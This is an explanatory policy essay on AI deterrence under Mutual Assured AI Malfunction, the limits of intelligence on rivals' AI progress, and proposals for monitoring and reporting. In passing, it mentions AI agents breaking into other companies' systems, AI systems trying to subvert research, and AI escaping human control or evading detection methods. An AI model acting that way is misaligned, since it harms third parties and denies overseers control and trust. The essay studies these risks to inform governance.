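Some strategists want states to do more than prepare for a rival's jump. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt used to run Google. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The concern is that such a project could produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains.

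The threat assumes that states can follow each other's progress closely enough to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold disputes this in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state could miss a real advance and then face a rival with superintelligence. It could also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was racing ahead, and start an unnecessary conflict.

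Arnold expects such errors for four reasons:

- Chips and data centers are unreliable guides to progress, because better algorithms and data can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 is the main example.
- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.
- Many companies, some with several sites, may share the work.
- Spying that is good enough to measure a rival's progress is also good enough to steal it. Each side will therefore hide more, and may spread false information to make its progress look slower.

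A state that suspects its rival is about to attack also has a reason to attack first. Another critique, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, argues that the red lines that would trigger sabotage are unclear and can't be monitored. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute, questions the common assumption that great powers will recognize the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence.

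Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM's talks, inspections and gradual escalation would make the race less dangerous. They also say that most projections put months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They don't think deterrence needs an exact red line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

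A policy of sabotage can turn a false alarm into an attack, though the reply is right that a race would be dangerous without MAIM too. In the invented example, 89% of attacks launched after one signal would hit a project that had made no jump. After two independent signals, 58% would. Starting with a diplomatic protest or a minor cyberattack makes a mistake less damaging, but escalating from there takes time, and nobody has been able to test the projections of months to years.

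Deterrence can tolerate missed signals better than false ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models countries that have agreed to restrain AI development. If monitors make *m* findings a month on average, and a cheater needs *w* months to secure its head start, then:

Chance of catching the cheater in time = 1 − e^(−*m* × *w*)

The paper calculates that about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months, would be enough to deter cheating when there is a 12-month head start to protect. At that rate, a cheater would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, six times as many. If a cheater needed only one month and the stakes were otherwise the same, deterrence alone would require 0.38 findings a month.

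The formula covers only advances that monitors miss. False alarms also matter, because a country that expects its rivals to attack it by mistake has less reason to obey the agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests combining better visibility with limits on AI infrastructure, so that cheating would take longer.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then carry out serious sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that detecting a jump in AI capabilities is only part of the problem.

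Delaney also points out that supporters of MAIM might want developers to stop short of the strongest security, so that rivals can keep watching. IFP recommends nearly the opposite, that American agencies help companies catch and mislead foreign spies.

### From the analyst to the decision

Most warnings should lead to something much milder than sabotage. A simple rule gives the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile:

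Probability needed = cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would prevent

Suppose a bank could spend $1 million on emergency security work that would save it $20 million if the jump were real. It should act once the probability of a jump reaches 5%, so the single signal in the earlier example would be enough. Forcing a developer to shut down its data centers could cost billions, so officials would want far stronger evidence. An analyst who warns no one until the case is nearly certain is applying the standard for a shutdown to everyone, including the bank.

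In the United States, CAISI's analysts work deep inside the Commerce Department, and an official who receives an alarming report may first have to work out which agency should handle it. IFP wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. It also wants the White House to make Commerce the lead department for frontier AI, while the NSA handles companies' security and other agencies deal with risks in their own fields.

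The people who receive a warning first often can't act on it. CAISI and AISI can't order a developer to stop. The Commerce Department can use export controls, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. A hospital can update its software without anyone's permission, but it will probably be among the last to receive the warning.

Classification causes some of the delay. If an intercepted message reveals a jump in AI capability at a Chinese company, only people with the right clearance can read it. IFP recommends putting the CIA, NSA and FBI teams that work on Chinese technology in one place, and giving analysts across the agencies access to all the raw intelligence on it. Those analysts could combine two weak signals, or notice that both came from the same source. But every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and the agencies could lose the source if there is a leak.

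Before an agency warns a company, it has to remove any details that would reveal how it got the information. The company may need those details, as readers of the NSA's vague encryption warning found in December.

Analysts may never see the evidence they need to give a warning, because companies keep it secret for commercial reasons. According to Bollinger and colleagues, the most revealing evidence is in cloud companies' logs, billing records and network data, and those companies have little incentive to volunteer it. IFP says neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident in which its agents broke into other companies' systems.

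These delays can make a warning much less useful. In August, IFP estimated that Chinese organizations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare. Spending two months on clearances and company lawyers would halve that time.

Bollinger and colleagues observe that open-source investigations take hours, days or weeks, and propose that AI sort the incoming material while people check what it flags. That would save time, but the checking could become a formality. They cite reports of military officers approving AI-selected targets after checks as short as 20 seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. An official who sees 98 false alarms for every 12 real ones could also stop looking closely and start dismissing them all.

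### What the main proposals would fix

| Proposal | Gap it would close | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State monitoring of foreign computing power | Unreported data centers | No public estimate | Software gains stay hidden |
| A larger CAISI with access to senior officials | Too few experts; slow route to decisions | At least $84 million a year | Companies can refuse access |
| A federated international monitoring body | Scattered evidence; governments that nobody briefs | About $50 million over two to three years | No power to demand data |
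| Reporting on automated AI research | Software gains in existing data centers | Low for some measures, high for others | Companies supply the numbers |

IFP wants intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing power and how they use it. The agencies would combine spying with satellite images and records of chip shipments, much as they track nuclear material to support international inspectors. This could uncover a data center that no company has announced. Learning how a rival uses its chips would be much harder and depend on the kind of spying that Arnold fears could worsen tensions.

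The tools vary in maturity. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate espionage and tracking chip shipments as high in technological readiness, meaning they face no technical obstacle. They rate chips that securely report their own location as low. IFP also describes meters that could infer the type of work a data center's chips are doing from its power use. Satellites can't provide this information, but the operator would have to let someone install the meter. IFP says that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on such verification technology.

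The $84 million for CAISI would pay for 184 staff. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has suggested $50–100 million a year. IFP would also place some CAISI staff inside the companies, where they could learn about internal models early. The companies would have to agree to this, and working alongside a developer's employees every day might make the staff slower to criticize that developer.

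Bollinger and colleagues want a body that belongs to no single country, modeled partly on the network of clinics and laboratories that watches for disease outbreaks. Governments, AI safety institutes, universities and volunteers would contribute to it. It could warn countries that American companies don't brief, and it would watch AI systems in use at home as well as abroad. However, they designed it to detect AI escaping human control, so it might miss a jump in capabilities that caused no misbehavior. With more contributors, it would also need to check carefully that separate reports don't all come from the same source, such as a single post on X.

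Bollinger and colleagues prefer to fund the body with philanthropic money because it is independent of the companies. But they acknowledge that most donors in this field are in the United States and Britain, that nobody elected them, and that they have their own ideas about which AI risks matter. They propose limits on how much any one donor or region can give. They also warn that companies could gain influence by lending computing power, that spies would want the body's data, and that publishing detailed detection methods would help AI systems and their operators evade detection.

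Reporting on automated research is the only one of these proposals aimed directly at software gains. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, set out 14 measures and stress that they work best in combination. For example, if AI is making more of a company's high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone. Four of the measures seem to them promising for confidential reports to governments:

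- how far AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions
- how often AI systems try to subvert the research
- how the company divides its computing power among different activities
- what share of research spending goes on computing

Some of this information is much easier to collect than the rest. A company already knows its headcount and spending. Tracking how researchers use their time would require new software and raise privacy concerns, and controlled trials comparing people with AI would need skilled, expensive participants. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might receive industry-wide totals to protect trade secrets, but totals could hide a sharp acceleration at one company. If one of five equal companies doubled its pace of research and the others stayed the same, the industry average would rise by only 20%.

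Companies may object that even confidential figures could help a competitor. IFP considers this concern manageable, except for real breakthroughs, because most leading developers in the United States and China probably understand the general science already. Yet IFP wants companies to publish their research figures voluntarily, and would reserve legal requirements for subjects such as risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection.

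In a January 2026 workshop report, CSET described the evidence on automated research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases." A company that has just made a sudden advance and wants to keep its lead has the most reason to stop releasing figures. Confidential reporting required by law would deal with this better than voluntary publication, though someone would still have to check the numbers.

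The AI Incident Reporting Act, before Congress since June 2026, comes close to a legal early-warning system. It would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later, would have developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. Neither bill would give the US government much information about a model that DeepSeek was using inside China. The government would still depend on spies, chip counts and whatever DeepSeek chose to publish.
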